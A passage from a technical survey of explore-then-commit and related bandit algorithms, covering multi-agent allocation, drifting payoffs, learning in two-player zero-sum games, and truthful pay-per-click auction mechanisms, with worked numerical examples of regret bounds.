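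In both kinds of experiment, the welfare of the most endorsed strategies rose quickly and levelled off near the optimum. The explore-then-commit agents explored for a million phases of 200 or 250 rounds. The online agents used c = 350,000 and still explored in about 62 per cent of their million phases, so the experiment gives little evidence of how they behave once exploration is rare. The theorems require far more phases. When all 19,683 joint strategies qualify, ζ is below 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, so κ must exceed 10¹⁸ phases. As with the original single-bit algorithm, the agents learned much faster than the proof guarantees.

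### When the gap is unknown

Agents who do not know the gap can still get close to logarithmic regret if they increase the amount of exploration per stage slowly and without limit. Chang and colleagues use this approach in their method for private payoffs, and Leshem (2023) applies it to fair allocation in *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits*.

In Leshem's model, n agents share n resources, such as wireless channels. Each agent has its own unknown mean payoff for each resource, and agents who choose the same resource in the same round get nothing. Each agent sees only its own payoffs and whether it collided. The goal is to maximize welfare, defined as the mean payoff of the worst-off agent. The gap Δ is the difference between the best and next-best welfare levels.

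Play proceeds in stages. In stage k, the agents explore the resources in rotation, agree on an allocation and repeat it for 2^k rounds. They keep all their exploration data, and by stage k each agent has tried each resource A·k·f(k) times in total, where A is a constant and f is a slowly growing function. For payoffs between 0 and 1, once the search for an allocation is precise enough, the chance of a wrong allocation is at most 2n²·exp(−Δ²·A·k·f(k)/8). Multiplying by the 2^k rounds in which the agents would repeat the mistake gives an expected loss of at most

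2n² · exp(k·(ln 2 − Δ²·A·f(k)/8)).

If f were constant, these losses would shrink from stage to stage only when A·f exceeded 8 ln 2/Δ², which the agents cannot check without knowing the gap Δ. If f grows without limit, A·f eventually passes this threshold whatever the gap is, and the losses then shrink so fast that their total is finite. A growing f also requires more exploration. T rounds contain about log₂ T stages, so each agent tries each resource about A·log₂ T·f(log₂ T) times, which exceeds logarithmic growth by the factor f(log₂ T).

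The agents must also agree on an allocation without revealing their estimates. They do this by testing whether every agent can have a resource that it values at or above a threshold τ. Each agent bids for resources that meet the threshold by its own estimates and uses collisions to decide when to bid elsewhere. After at most n²(n − 1) + n rounds, or 910 for ten agents, they all know whether τ is feasible. They then use binary search to narrow down the highest feasible τ.

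These tests account for the n³ factor in Leshem's regret bound, which is of order n³ · ln T · f(ln T). Earlier methods for the same problem also had nearly logarithmic regret, but their bounds grew exponentially with the number of agents. Regret of order ln T is unavoidable, and it is not known whether agents can achieve exactly that order without sharing their payoffs.

With f(k) = log₂(k + 1), the bound grows like ln T · ln ln T. Over a million rounds, f reaches only about 4.4, so the extra factor is modest. But the bound also hides a very large constant. For a gap of 0.1, A·f must exceed 555 before the argument applies. With A = 50, f passes 11.1 at about stage 2,200, after some 2^2200 rounds, so the argument gives no guarantee at any horizon that could occur.

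Leshem calls the constant a pessimistic worst case, and the simulations support this. With eight agents, A = 100 and a gap of about 0.03, the share of runs with a wrong allocation fell to about one in a thousand by stage 24. In a test with ten agents and six million rounds, median regret was about 140,000, compared with 500,000 reported for an earlier method. The payoffs in that comparison had normally distributed noise, which the theorem does not cover.

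### When payoffs change

All these schedules explore less often over time and rely on old data indefinitely. That is a mistake when the means drift, because estimates lose accuracy as they age. If each mean can move by up to δ per round, a joint action that leads by 0.1 can lose its lead in as few as 0.1/(2δ) rounds, because it may get worse while its rival improves. With a drift of one millionth per round, this could happen after 50,000 rounds.

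The agents therefore have to cut exploitation short, discard their old estimates and explore again. Suppose they repeat a cycle of K exploration rounds and M exploitation rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their average loss per round is about K/M from exploration, √(N/K) from estimation error and δM from drift. The best cycle makes these three equal, with

M = N^(1/4)·δ^(−3/4) and K = √(N/δ).

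With nine joint actions (N = 9) and a drift of one millionth (δ = 10⁻⁶), the agents would explore for 3,000 rounds, exploit for about 55,000, and then repeat the cycle. Their loss per round is of order (Nδ)^(1/4) however long they play, so the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

A fixed cycle explores more than it needs to when one option is far ahead and commits too early when two are close. Ghosh, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Competing Bandits in Non-Stationary Matching Markets*, use the data to set how long to explore and how long to exploit. In their model, n ranked agents compete for q resources. If several agents request the same resource, the highest-ranked one gets it and the others get nothing. Agent 1's benchmark is the resource that is best for it at the time, agent 2's is the best for it among those left, and so on. Each agent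 has its own regret, and nobody maximises joint welfare.

Agent 1 tries the resources in turn until one has a clear lead in recent trials. If this takes s rounds, the lead is probably around √(q ln T/s), and the time drift needs to overturn it is proportional to its size. The agent therefore plays the leading resource until (2/δ)·√(q ln T/s) rounds after it began to explore. With four resources, a horizon of a million rounds and δ = 10⁻⁶, an agent that finds a leader after 10,000 rounds commits to it for another 139,000. If the search takes 100,000 rounds, the commitment would have ended at round 47,000, before the search finished. The result is then already out of date, so the agent explores again without committing.

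Agent 2 can commit to a resource only while agent 1 is committed, and must resume exploring when agent 1 does. If agent 2 settled on one resource while agent 1 was still trying them all, the two would keep colliding, so agent 2 has to keep rotating too, even if it has already identified its best resource. Ghosh and colleagues call this forced exploration. Agent 2 uses the time spent waiting to work out its best choice for each resource agent 1 might take, so it can often commit as soon as agent 1 does.

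To bound regret, Ghosh and colleagues divide play into blocks of up to about δ^(−2/3)·(q ln T)^(1/3) rounds. If λ is the smallest gap that agent 1 faces in a block, measured over a recent window, agent 1 loses at most order q ln T/λ in that block. Forced exploration adds a term of order q ln T/λ² to agent 2's regret, because both agents explore for about that many rounds. Agent 1 loses little in each of them when its options are nearly equal, but agent 2 may still lose a lot. With λ = 0.1, agent 2's added term is ten times agent 1's bound, however easy agent 2's own choice is.

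Ghosh and colleagues describe this regret as logarithmic, which is true within each block. For a fixed drift, though, the number of blocks grows almost in proportion to T, and so does the bound. A single block covers the whole horizon only if δ is below about √(q ln T)/T^(3/2). With four resources and a million rounds, this requires each mean to move by less than 0.01 in total. Without drift, the bound has essentially the same order as the best known for fixed preferences.

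In the basic version, agents post their commitments on a shared board. Two agents can do without the board, because agent 2 can infer from an unexpected collision that agent 1 has started or stopped exploring. Agent 2 may need up to q rounds to notice, so the guarantee then requires the drift to be about q times slower. With more agents, whoever loses a collision must also learn who won it.

In simulations with three agents and four resources, the lower-ranked agents did much better than under a method designed for fixed preferences, while agent 1 did about equally well under both. All the agents need to know δ in advance. If the true drift is faster than they assume, they keep using resources that are no longer the best available. Ghosh and colleagues knew of no method that avoids this requirement, even for a single agent.

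## What does exploring first achieve when the players' interests conflict?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero for every joint action. If welfare weights both players equally, all joint actions therefore have the same welfare and none is best. The players can instead look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither gains by switching alone.

### Equilibrium, value and regret

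Write A(i,j) for the row player's mean payoff when it plays row i and its opponent plays column j. The column player receives −A(i,j), so it wants A(i,j) to be low. Take this game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Row 2** | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The joint action (1,1) is a pure equilibrium because 0.5 is the highest payoff in its column and the lowest in its row. The value of the game is also 0.5. The row player earns at least that much on average by playing row 1, whatever its opponent does, and the column player concedes at most that much on average by playing column 1.

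The three-by-three example used so far has no pure equilibrium if agent 2 tries to lower the payoff instead of raising it. Agent 2 can hold the payoff to 0.3 or less if agent 1 always plays the same action, while agent 1 can get at least 0.5 if agent 2 always plays the same action. The players then need mixed strategies, which choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Here, agent 1 can guarantee an average payoff of 0.443 by playing action 1 with probability 5/7 and action 3 with probability 2/7. Agent 2 can keep the average from going any higher by playing action 2 with probability 5/7 and action 3 with probability 2/7.

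Two measures of regret are common in such games. External regret compares a player's total payoff with what its best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual choices. Nash regret compares that total with what the player would have earned by receiving the value of the game in every round.

Nash regret can be negative, because the game's value is only what a player can guarantee, and a player can earn more when the opponent plays badly. If the players in the two-by-two game try each joint action once, the row player earns a total of 2.4 on average, compared with 2 from earning the value of 0.5 in each of the four rounds. Its Nash regret is therefore −0.4, and the column player's is +0.4. The two players' regrets always sum to zero, so a negative regret may reflect the opponent's mistakes rather than the player's skill.

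Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, also use a measure that cannot be negative. For each joint action, they add up what each player could gain by switching actions while the other does not. This sum is called the deviation gap here, written Δ(i,j).

| Joint action | Value minus row player's payoff | Row player could gain | Column player could gain | Deviation gap |
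|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,2) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (2,1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (2,2) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The analysis treats the total of the deviation gaps as the players' combined external regret, but the total is only an upper bound on it. Playing each joint action once gives a total of 1.2 but a combined external regret of only 0.8. The total is larger because the deviation gap is measured against the best reply in each round, whereas external regret is measured against one fixed action for all rounds.

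### Trying every joint action, then playing the equilibrium

Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis assume that one controller directs both players and that the game has a unique pure equilibrium. The players try each of the N joint actions m times, then play a pure equilibrium of the game given by the average observed payoffs for the remaining T − K rounds. Payoffs are σ-subgaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Payoffs between 0 and 1 satisfy this with σ = 1/2.

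An inferior joint action looks like an equilibrium only if its average is at least as high as the others in its column and no higher than the others in its row. Suppose the row player could really gain a by switching and the column player could gain b. The first comparison misleads the players with probability at most exp(−ma²/4σ²), and the second with probability at most exp(−mb²/4σ²). Both must fail, so the smaller bound applies. The larger of a² and b² is at least (a + b)²/4, which gives

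regret ≤ m · Σ Δ(i,j) + (T − K) · Σ Δ(i,j) · exp(−mΔ(i,j)²/(16σ²)).

This is the usual split into an exploration part and an exploitation part, with deviation gaps in place of welfare gaps.

The published theorem gives a bound on the row player's Nash regret, but the bound is wrong because it multiplies an upper bound on the number of plays by the value minus the payoff, which can be negative, instead of by the deviation gap. For example, if payoffs in the two-by-two game have no noise, one trial of each joint action reveals the equilibrium, and the row player's Nash regret is −0.4 for any longer horizon. But with σ = 1/2, m = 1 and T = 1,000, the published upper bound is −359. Deviation gaps are never negative, and they are at least as large as either player's loss relative to the value, so the corrected bound covers both players' Nash regret.

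To choose m, Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis consider a game with two rows and one column. With Δ as the difference between the rows, regret is at most

mΔ + TΔ · exp(−mΔ²/(16σ²)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(mΔ²/(16σ²)) = Δ²T/(16σ²), so

m = (16σ²/Δ²) · ln(Δ²T/(16σ²)),

rounded up, with a minimum of one trial. This is the known-gap plan from the section on exploration length with different constants. When the logarithm is positive, regret is at most

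Δ + (16σ²/Δ) · (1 + ln(Δ²T/(16σ²))),

where the first Δ allows for rounding up. Regret also cannot exceed TΔ.

The smaller of the two bounds is at most of order Δ + √T. Let x = Δ√T/(4σ). If x is below 1, then TΔ is below 4σ√T. Otherwise, the second part of the longer bound equals 4σ√T · (1 + 2 ln x)/x, and the fraction is at most 1.22. Regret is therefore at most Δ + 4.9σ√T, or about 2,430 for a million rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1.

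This result requires the players to know Δ so that they can choose m. It also describes only an ordinary choice between two options, because with one column the column player has no decision to make. In larger games, the √T rate fails even when the players know the gaps, and equal exploration brings back the T^(2/3) rate, as in the earlier case of two nearly equal actions and a much worse third.

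The formula is also cautious. In the two-by-two game with a million rounds, Δ = 0.2 gives 922 trials of each joint action and an exploration loss of about 1,110. A direct argument gives a much shorter phase. The joint action (1,1) remains the only equilibrium of the averages if its average is above that of (2,1) and below that of (1,2). By Hoeffding's inequality, each comparison fails with probability at most exp(−0.04m), so regret is at most

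1.2m + 1,000,000 × 0.6 × 2e^(−0.04m).

The best m is 265, and the bound is about 350. This argument also covers runs in which the averages have no pure equilibrium, a case for which the published algorithm has no rule.

### Dropping joint actions during play

Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis give a second algorithm that does not require the gap to be known. It starts with a guess of 4σ for the gap and proceeds in stages, dropping joint actions as evidence accumulates.

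1. Try each remaining joint action as many times as the formula above prescribes for the current guess.
2. Drop every joint action from which the averages suggest that either player could gain more than half the guess by switching.
3. Halve the guess and repeat. Once only one joint action remains, play it until the end.

In the two-by-two game with a million rounds, the first four stages use 14, 50, 177 and 619 trials. After each stage, the players drop the joint actions from which a player seems able to gain more than a threshold by deviating, and the thresholds are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In a typical run, they drop (2,2) after the second stage, because the column player could gain 0.6 by deviating from it, and the other two inferior joint actions after the fourth. The deviation gaps then total about 550, half of what the 922-trial plan loses, although the players started without knowing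 the gap.

The regret bound sums one term per joint action, each of order ln(TΔ²)/Δ, where Δ is that joint action's gap. The constants are large, and the terms add up to about 6,000 here, excluding one that matters only when some gap is below 0.0033. A third algorithm tries the joint actions favoured by the estimated equilibrium up to twice as often, and its bound has the same order.

In simulations of two-by-two games over 10,000 rounds, both elimination algorithms had lower regret than explore-then-commit. But Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis drew the exploration length at random from a list, so the experiment does not show how explore-then-commit would have performed with a well-chosen length.

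### How often does a pure equilibrium exist?

Pure equilibria are common only in small games. If the payoffs in a table with r rows and c columns are independent draws from one continuous distribution, a pure equilibrium exists with probability

r! · c!/(r + c − 1)!.

Cover (1966), in *The Probability That a Random Game Is Unfair*, credits this result to a 1957 article by A. J. Goldman. The proof is short. An entry is an equilibrium if all r − 1 others in its column are lower and all c − 1 others in its row are higher. These r + c − 1 entries, including the entry itself, have (r + c − 1)! equally likely orderings, of which (r − 1)! · (c − 1)! satisfy both conditions. Without ties, a table has at most one pure equilibrium, so the probability that it has one is the sum of the probabilities for its rc entries.

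The formula gives the probability of a pure equilibrium as 2/3 for two-by-two games, 0.3 for three-by-three games and 0.04 for five-by-five games. For ten-by-ten games it gives about 0.0001, or one game in 9,200. In *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints*, Cook (2020) checked this by generating 10,000 random four-by-three tables. The formula predicts a pure equilibrium in 20 per cent of them, and 19.97 per cent had one.

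Conflict makes pure equilibria rare. In *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, Roberts compares the formula for the expected number of pure equilibria in random zero-sum games with those for two other kinds of random game. When the players' payoffs are independent, the expected number is exactly 1 for every table size. When they share one payoff, it is rc/(r + c − 1), or about 5.3 for a ten-by-ten table. Players who know nothing about a large zero-sum game have little reason to expect a pure equilibrium. Real games are not random tables, though, and a game in which each player has one clearly superior action has a pure equilibrium at any size.

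### Does one controller have to direct both players?

Central control is natural when someone trains two players against each other in a simulation, but real opponents may refuse to explore. In the two-by-two game, trying every joint action equally often gives the row player an average of 0.6 per round, which is 0.1 more than the column player has to concede. The column player could avoid this loss by always playing column 1, and the row player would then learn nothing about column 2.

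Players don't need a controller if both run a suitable fully sequential strategy, such as Tsallis-INF, which chooses actions at random and gradually favours those with higher estimated payoffs. Each player estimates how each action would have done using only its own payoffs and the probabilities with which it chose its actions. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) proves that if both players use Tsallis-INF and a pure equilibrium exists, their regret grows only logarithmically.

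*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to opponents who may play in any way. The result requires a strict equilibrium, in which a player who switches alone does strictly worse. Leaving out constants, the coefficient of ln T in the two-by-two game is 1/0.2 + 1/0.2 = 10 when both players use Tsallis-INF, but 1/(0.2 × 0.2) = 25 against an arbitrary opponent. Such an opponent can occasionally play column 2 to make row 2 look almost as good as row 1. Ito and colleagues proved that a player who sees only its own payoffs cannot, in general, avoid having a product of the two gaps in the denominator.

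A player who also sees the opponent's actions can keep a separate average for each joint action. In Maximin-UCB, another algorithm in the same paper, the player adds a margin for uncertainty to each average, then plays the row whose lowest total is highest. The coefficient in the example falls to 5, because (2,1) is the only joint action that gives the row player less than the value.

These logarithmic bounds matter only at very long horizons. With the published constants, the logarithmic bound for Tsallis-INF in the two-by-two game is about 160,000 after a million rounds, while its √T bound is about 11,300. The logarithmic bound becomes smaller only after roughly 400 million rounds.

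Ito and colleagues measure regret against the best payoff that a single fixed action can guarantee. This benchmark equals the value of the game when a pure equilibrium exists and is lower otherwise. In the zero-sum version of the three-by-three example, the benchmark is 0.3 and the value is 0.443. The regret bound stays below about 340 however long play lasts, but it is much weaker than a guarantee against the value, because a player could earn 0.143 less than the value in every round and still have no regret by this measure.

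### Why mixed equilibria are harder to learn

Exploring first still gives a worst-case guarantee when the equilibrium is mixed, as long as the players can try every joint action. If every average is within r of the true mean, the row player's equilibrium strategy for the estimated table guarantees an expected payoff of at least the game's value minus 2r. The proof is the same as for choosing the joint action with the highest average.

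When the players' interests conflict, exploring first no longer achieves the fast rate for games with large gaps. In a game where the row player receives 2/3 at (1,1), 1/3 at (2,2) and nothing elsewhere, it should play row 1 with probability 1/3, which guarantees the value of the game, 2/9 or about 0.222. If estimation error leads it to use a probability of 0.30, an opponent who notices can play column 1 and reduce its expected payoff to 0.200, a loss that halves when the error halves.

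Small estimation errors do no harm when the equilibrium is pure, because the estimated equilibrium usually stays at the same joint action. When the equilibrium is mixed, every error shifts the probabilities, and an opponent can exploit the shift. If the row player explores for K rounds and then commits, the loss per round falls only as 1/√K, so the best exploration length and the regret both grow as T^(2/3), even in this easy game.

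Updating the estimates after every round helps, but the error in round t is still about 1/√t, which adds up to order √T over T rounds. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, proved that playing the equilibrium of the estimated table cannot guarantee a smaller total, even if the player sees a noisy version of the whole table in every round. The proof uses two two-by-two games whose payoffs differ by about 1/√T. A player who ignores the opponent's actions behaves almost identically in both, and an opponent who always gives the best reply makes that player lose heavily in one of them.

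Adding a margin for uncertainty to each average does not solve the problem. In the game with payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3, Maiti and colleagues consider an opponent who plays close to its equilibrium for half the horizon and then exploits the row player's errors. The margins distort the row player's probabilities by about √(ln T/T) and shrink too slowly to correct the distortion in the remaining time.

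Maiti and colleagues prefer Nash regret to external regret for such problems because external regret can grow even while a player is winning. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can force external regret of order √T on a player who learns well, even though the opponent loses a constant amount per round. They also proved that, in two-by-two games whose equilibrium mixes both actions, no strategy can guarantee external regret below order √T. This holds even for a player who knows every payoff, because the player still has to predict the opponent.

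### Using the opponent's moves to correct errors

To do better than √T, the row player has to learn from how its opponent exploits it. Suppose the row player plays row 1 with probability 0.30, which is slightly too low, and its opponent responds with column 1. Row 1 gives it a higher payoff than row 2 in that column, so the row player raises the probability a little each time it sees column 1. If the opponent persists, the probability soon passes 1/3, and column 1 then gives the row player more than the value of the game.

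Maiti and colleagues use this idea after an initial phase of order ln T rounds. In that phase, the player uses the estimated equilibrium until it knows which actions the true equilibrium includes. It then makes small adjustments around its estimate in runs of doubling length. If the player sees a noisy version of the whole table in each round, Nash regret is of order (ln T)² for tables of any size. Under bandit feedback, they proved a bound of this kind only for two-by-two games. The obstacle in larger games is that the opponent chooses the columns and can play some of them rarely or never.

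*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses an algorithm called Optimistic Payoff Balancing to remove the restriction to two-by-two games. After each round, the player sees only its own noisy payoff and the opponent's action. The opponent may know the true payoffs, the history and even the player's current action probabilities.

1. Give every joint action with too few observations the highest possible payoff, and use the average for the rest.
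2. Find a reference strategy close to the best one for this table. If several strategies are equally good, choose one that leaves room to adjust the probabilities.
3. Compare the columns that would hold the reference strategy to the value, starting with the ones the player knows most accurately. These comparisons show which adjustments to make when each column comes up.
4. Adjust the strategy after each of the opponent's moves, within a range that is narrower where the estimates are more accurate.

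The player rebuilds the table when the count for a joint action reaches a threshold h, and again each time that count doubles. The algorithm has no separate exploration phase. The high payoffs in step 1 encourage the player to try poorly known joint actions, and the adjustments in step 4 make up for the losses from estimation errors. The algorithm needs a horizon set in advance, so the player restarts it on the squaring schedule described earlier, with horizons of 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on.

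Zhang proved that Nash regret is at most C · (1 + ln T)² for every horizon T, where C depends only on the game. The player doesn't need to know the gaps or the horizon, and the game can have more than one equilibrium. But the thresholds are very high. In a two-by-two game, a player who reaches round one million is in a run planned for 4.3 billion rounds, with h about 17,800. The proof allows a loss of up to 142,000 in that run just for collecting enough observations. The theorem settles how regret grows, but it doesn't show that the method works well over a million rounds.

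A player who cannot see the opponent's actions can't achieve this rate in every game. Ito and colleagues use a game in which the row player loses 1 at (2,2) and nothing elsewhere. The opponent plays column 2 with probability 1/√T, so row 2 loses only 1/√T per round on average. If each payoff the player receives is a random +1 or −1 whose mean is the game's payoff for that pair of actions, T rounds are too few to tell reliably which row is better. Swapping the rows gives a second game, and the player must have regret of order √T in at least one of the two.

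### Keeping every round close to equilibrium

Players can have low total regret even when their current strategies are far from equilibrium. Many methods guarantee only that the average of all past strategies approaches an equilibrium, so an opponent can still exploit the latest strategy. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) studies the strategies players use in each round. Both players run the same algorithm and see each other's actions and a common noisy payoff.

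For mixed strategies, the deviation gap is again the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone. With d actions per player, the gap in round t is at most of order √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors, and this bound holds with high probability for all rounds at once. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except in the logarithmic factors. Summing the bounds over T rounds gives a total of order √(dT), so the result does not imply polylogarithmic regret.

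The players explore and exploit at the same time in each phase of the algorithm, and never commit to a fixed pair of strategies. They start each phase with a pair of strategies whose deviation gap is at most e, and try to halve the gap. They mix these strategies with new ones that they are still learning, which keeps the deviation gap below 1.25e throughout a successful phase.

The constants are again large. For a two-by-two game and 95 per cent confidence, the first phase lasts at least 4.8 million rounds. This guarantees only that the deviation gap is at most 1, when the largest possible gap is 2 for payoffs between −1 and 1.

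## Why do truthful auctions need a separate exploration phase?

In an auction, agents can also interfere with learning by lying about how much an outcome is worth to them. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies a search engine that sells one advertising slot over T rounds. Each of n advertisers has one ad. Advertiser i gains a private value vᵢ from every click, and users click its ad with an unknown probability μᵢ, its click rate. Before the first round, each advertiser submits a bid, its reported value per click. In each round, the search engine shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks. Advertisers pay after the last round.

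Showing ad i produces expected welfare of μᵢvᵢ. Payments do not affect welfare because they only move money from the advertisers to the auctioneer. So if everyone bids honestly, the auctioneer faces an ordinary bandit problem with n options, and regret has its usual meaning.

A mechanism consists of an allocation rule, which chooses the ads, and a payment rule. It is truthful if no advertiser can gain by misreporting its value, whatever the others bid and whichever ads users would click. This requirement is strong because an advertiser must have no reason to regret an honest bid even after seeing all the clicks.

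### What a truthful payment depends on

A theorem by Roger Myerson, later extended by Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos, determines the payments. Let C(x) be the number of clicks an advertiser would get by bidding x, with everything else fixed. C(x) must never fall as x rises. If an advertiser with no value for clicks pays nothing, then one that bids b must pay

b · C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x) dx.

In effect, each click costs the lowest bid that would have won it. Suppose an advertiser would get no clicks by bidding below 0.2, 40 clicks by bidding between 0.2 and 0.6, and 100 by bidding higher. If it bids 1, it pays 0.2 for each of 40 clicks and 0.6 for each of the other 60, for a total of 44. An advertiser that bids its true value per click therefore buys exactly the clicks that cost less than they are worth to it.

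To use this formula, the auctioneer has to know how many clicks the advertiser would have received with lower bids. This can be impossible when the auctioneer learns during the auction. For example, suppose there are two rounds and two advertisers, and advertiser 2 bids 0.5. The allocation rule responds to advertiser 1's bid as follows.

- If the bid is above 0.5, show ad 1 in both rounds.
- If it is between 0.3 and 0.5, show ad 2 first. Show ad 2 again if the first user clicks it, and ad 1 otherwise.
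- If it is below 0.3, show ad 2 in both rounds.

Advertiser 1 bids 0.8, and both users click its ad. If the first user would also have clicked ad 2, advertiser 1 needed a bid of 0.5 to get any clicks, so it should pay 0.5 for each, or 1.0 in total. If the first user would have ignored ad 2, a bid of 0.3 would have won the second click, so advertiser 1 should pay 0.5 for the first click and 0.3 for the second, or 0.8 in total. The auctioneer can't tell which payment is right, because it never showed ad 2 to the first user.

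A compromise of 0.9 gives some advertisers a reason to bid dishonestly in both cases. If the first user would have clicked ad 2, an advertiser with a value of 0.46 gains nothing by bidding honestly but gains 0.02 by bidding above 0.5. If the first user would have ignored ad 2, an advertiser with a value of 0.55 gains 0.20 by bidding honestly and 0.25 by bidding 0.4.

Advertiser 1's bid determines whether the auctioneer learns about ad 2, and what the auctioneer learns can determine whether advertiser 1's ad appears later.

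### The characterisation

Babaioff and colleagues call a round influential if, for some set of bids, a different response from the user in that round would change which ad appears later. An allocation rule is exploration-separated if the ad in an influential round never depends on the bids. Their theorem for two advertisers covers allocation rules with three properties:

- The rule is deterministic.
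- It is scale-free, so multiplying all bids by the same positive number changes nothing.
- It is non-degenerate, a technical condition which roughly means that a small enough change in a bid leaves the relevant allocations unchanged.

For such a rule, some payment scheme makes the mechanism truthful and charges nothing to an advertiser with no value for clicks if and only if the rule is exploration-separated and pointwise monotone. A rule is pointwise monotone if an advertiser never loses a round by raising its bid, whatever the pattern of clicks.

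The auction therefore cannot use bids in rounds that supply information for later choices. The theorem doesn't require exploration to come first or to have a fixed length. The length of exploration may depend on clicks but not on bids.

With more than two advertisers, the exact condition is weaker than exploration separation, and the rule need not be scale-free. If a click in some round could affect whether advertiser i appears later, advertiser i must not be able to change which ad is shown in that round by raising its bid. For scale-free, pointwise monotone rules, this condition is equivalent to exploration separation if changing one advertiser's bid never moves a round from a second advertiser to a third.

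### Why √T is out of reach

Ordinary learners reach the √T rate by matching the length of exploration to the gap. In an auction, the gap depends on the bids, and a truthful mechanism cannot use the bids to decide how long to explore.

The table shows the expected regret in two auctions, each with two advertisers and a million rounds. The auctioneer divides the exploration rounds equally between the advertisers, then shows the ad with the higher product of bid and estimated click rate. The figures use a normal approximation.

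| Exploration rounds | Bids 1 and 0.5, click rates both 0.50 | Bids both 1, click rates 0.51 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 3,760 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 1,620 |
| 40,000 | 5,000 | 420 |

Users click each ad about half the time in both auctions, so the clicks look almost the same. A learner that could use the bids would stop exploring early in the first auction and keep exploring in the second. A truthful mechanism cannot use them this way, so it has to explore for about the same time in both.

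Babaioff and colleagues derive a lower bound on regret from this conflict by letting the difference in click rates shrink as T grows. For two advertisers, they set the difference at about T^(−1/3), which takes about T^(2/3) rounds to detect. Exploring for that long loses order T^(2/3) when the bids are far apart. Exploring for much less time loses about T^(−1/3) per round in a constant fraction of the T rounds when the bids are equal, which also adds up to order T^(2/3). For n advertisers, every deterministic exploration-separated rule has worst-case regret of at least order n^(1/3) · T^(2/3) times the highest possible value per click.

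Large gaps don't restore logarithmic regret either. If a rule's worst-case regret grows no faster than T^γ, with γ below 1, its regret on auctions with a fixed gap can still grow almost as fast as T^(2(1−γ)). With γ = 2/3, this exponent is also 2/3. Allowing worst-case regret to grow as fast as T^(3/4) lowers the fixed-gap exponent to 1/2.

### A mechanism that matches the bound

Explore-then-commit achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. In Babaioff and colleagues' version, the auctioneer first shows each ad (T/n)^(2/3) · (ln T)^(1/3) times for free and counts its clicks, cᵢ. In every remaining round, it shows the ad with the highest product of clicks and bid, cᵢbᵢ. For each click in these later rounds, the winner pays the second-highest product divided by its own click count from the free rounds.

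Suppose advertiser 1 bids 0.8 and gets 300 clicks during exploration, while advertiser 2 bids 0.6 and gets 350. Multiplying bids by clicks gives 240 and 210, so advertiser 1 wins. It pays 210/300 = 0.70 per click, the lowest bid that would still have won. A higher bid would not change the price, and a bid below 0.70 would lose clicks worth more than they cost.

The payment formula requires exploration to be free. An advertiser gets the same exploration clicks at any bid, so C(x) is constant for those rounds and the formula's two terms cancel. With two advertisers and a million rounds, the auctioneer gives away about 30,200 rounds. Nikhil Devanur and Sham Kakade independently found almost the same mechanism and proved a similar T^(2/3) bound for lost revenue.

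### Several slots

Search pages often have more than one advertising slot. In *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions*, Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2018) show that truthfulness restricts an auction much more if an ad's click rates in different slots can be unrelated. In a truthful auction, a higher bid may then win an advertiser a slot, but it cannot move the ad from one slot to another, because some user might click it only in the old position. Bids therefore cannot determine which winner gets which slot, and worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

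Better results are possible if each click rate is the product of an unknown factor for the ad and a known factor for the slot. The mechanism is then truthful only in expectation, when advertisers value their positions by the estimated click rates. Das Sarma and colleagues simulated this case with four advertisers and two slots. The auctioneer rotated the ads for the first T^(2/3) of T rounds, then used the estimates. For each horizon T, they drew 100T random sets of bids and click rates.

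Average regret was close to T^(2/3)/3, and the highest regret was close to 17T^(2/3)/3. For a horizon of 1,000, that means 100 exploration rounds, an average regret of about 33 and a maximum of about 567. The results fit the T^(2/3) rate but don't show that it is the best possible, because the simulation tried only one exploration length for each horizon.

### Random payments

A mechanism that picks at random among deterministic exploration-separated rules still has worst-case regret of order T^(2/3). Randomness helps more if the mechanism only has to be truthful on average over its own random choices. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) use this weaker requirement in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* to avoid calculating what would have happened at lower bids.

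The payment formula includes the area under C(x) between 0 and b, and a single random point gives an unbiased estimate of that area. The auctioneer therefore replaces each advertiser's bid, independently and with a small probability p, with a random lower one, then runs the allocation rule once on the resulting bids. Every advertiser pays its original bid for each click, but those whose bids were lowered also get a rebate of 1/p times their total payment. Dividing by p compensates for the rebate being rare. The auctioneer draws the lower bid from a slightly adjusted distribution because lowering bids also changes the expected number of clicks.

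The allocation rule must still be monotone, but upper confidence bounds satisfy this only on average over clicks. Suppose an auction has two rounds, and users would ignore either ad in the first and click either ad in the second. An advertiser might do better by lowering its bid to lose the first round and win the second. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins designed a rule that is monotone for every click pattern. It tests ads in rotation, drops those that are clearly worse, and gives their turns to a remaining ad without learning from the clicks on those turns.

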